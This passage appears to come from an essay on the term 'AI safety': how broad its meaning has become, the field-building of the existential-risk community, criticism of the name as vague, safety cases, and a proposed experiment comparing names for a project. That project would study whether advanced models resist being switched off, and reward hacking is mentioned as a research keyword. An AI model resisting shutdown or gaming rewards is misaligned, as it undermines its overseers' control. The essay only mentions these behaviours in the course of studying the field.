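People who want a broad meaning expect it to bring in allies, while people like Krueger complain that it dilutes the original purpose. Both could be right, since a name could attract people by leaving it unclear what they are joining.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study how the community concerned with existential risk became influential. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group whose members share both values and ideas about what counts as knowledge. They examine four of its activities: running web forums and careers advice, forecasting AI, doing research, and holding prize competitions. To introduce these activities, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language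 models. The student keeps reading the community's research and eventually notices that the ideas that shaped this career also shape the industry and government policy.

The name plays a fairly small part in this account. The student already knows that the campus group is worried about the future of humanity, so nobody has had to disguise the subject as ordinary product safety. Ahmed and colleagues give more weight to recruitment and money, including the large sums that the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022. His company's Future Fund closed when the company went bankrupt, but the community carried on. This account gives good reason to doubt that the community needed a broad name to succeed, but the name may still have helped. A minister or professor who had never heard of the campus group may have found "AI safety" easier to support than "preventing extinction".

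The study by Ahmed and colleagues also suggests that the community's members remained clear about its purpose even as the term's meaning widened. Fearnley and Habli quote its conclusion that AI safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". This evidence is limited because the study set out to describe the community that formed around effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, and explicitly excluded parallel communities. A study of engineers who test self-driving cars, whose work is also called AI safety, would have found a different purpose.

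The name also did not bring the founding community fully into the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. One technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that there was probably "some prejudice" in the AI safety community against research from traditional academia. If so, computer scientists could have accepted the phrase "AI safety" without growing much closer to that community.

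The clearest complaints about blurred boundaries come from outside the founding community. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's institute for ethics in AI, said that the declaration stretched "safety" to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared AI safety with the American workplace safety agency, asking readers to imagine that the agency also had to prevent discrimination and keep laid-off workers in their jobs. Its inspectors would then have to divide their time between physical hazards and employment disputes.

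The comparison is a better argument against a single agency than against a single name, since a broad field can have specialists, as public health does. A broad name becomes a problem when people use it in place of a more specific claim. For example, Fearnley and Habli cite research on how developers can count a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Jha and colleagues describe the same confusion over "alignment".

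They also describe a remedy that engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. It originated in Britain's nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. A company writing one for a companion chatbot would have to say which harms it had considered, such as self-harm, low mood or leaked conversations, and what it had done about each. Fearnley and Habli think a broader concept of safety could improve safety cases by pushing developers to specify which harms they mean. That seems right where a regulator or customer insists on seeing the argument. Press releases and summit declarations don't have to meet that standard, and that is where Tasioulas and others found the word "safety" too vague.

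The recent studies sorted papers by subject, so they don't measure how often each name is used. Roytburg and Miller chart the growth of safety and ethics research from year to year, but "AI safety" is only one of their 114 safety keywords, so a paper on reward hacking counts even if it never uses the phrase. A yearly count of papers with "AI safety", "AI alignment", "AI existential safety" or "AI security" in their titles would show which names had spread, though not whether a name had *caused* anyone to accept the work. "AI safety" became much more visible around 2023, but so did AI itself, and politicians might have created institutes under almost any name.

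The survey by Bo and colleagues also doesn't show how researchers understand the names, because its questions were about their methods. Someone who ticked both "technical" and "governance" could believe that governance is part of AI safety, or could work in both areas and consider them separate.

An experiment could test both sides of the dispute fairly cheaply. Researchers could describe a project to study whether advanced models resist being switched off, and show the description to several thousand people, including officials, computer scientists and members of the public. The project would be labelled "AI safety" for a random third of them, "AI existential safety" for another third and "AI security" for the rest. Participants would say whether they would fund the project and then, without rereading the description, say which harms it was meant to prevent. If "AI safety" drew the most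 support but its readers were also the most likely to answer "car crashes" or "biased hiring", the name would be increasing support for the project while obscuring its purpose.
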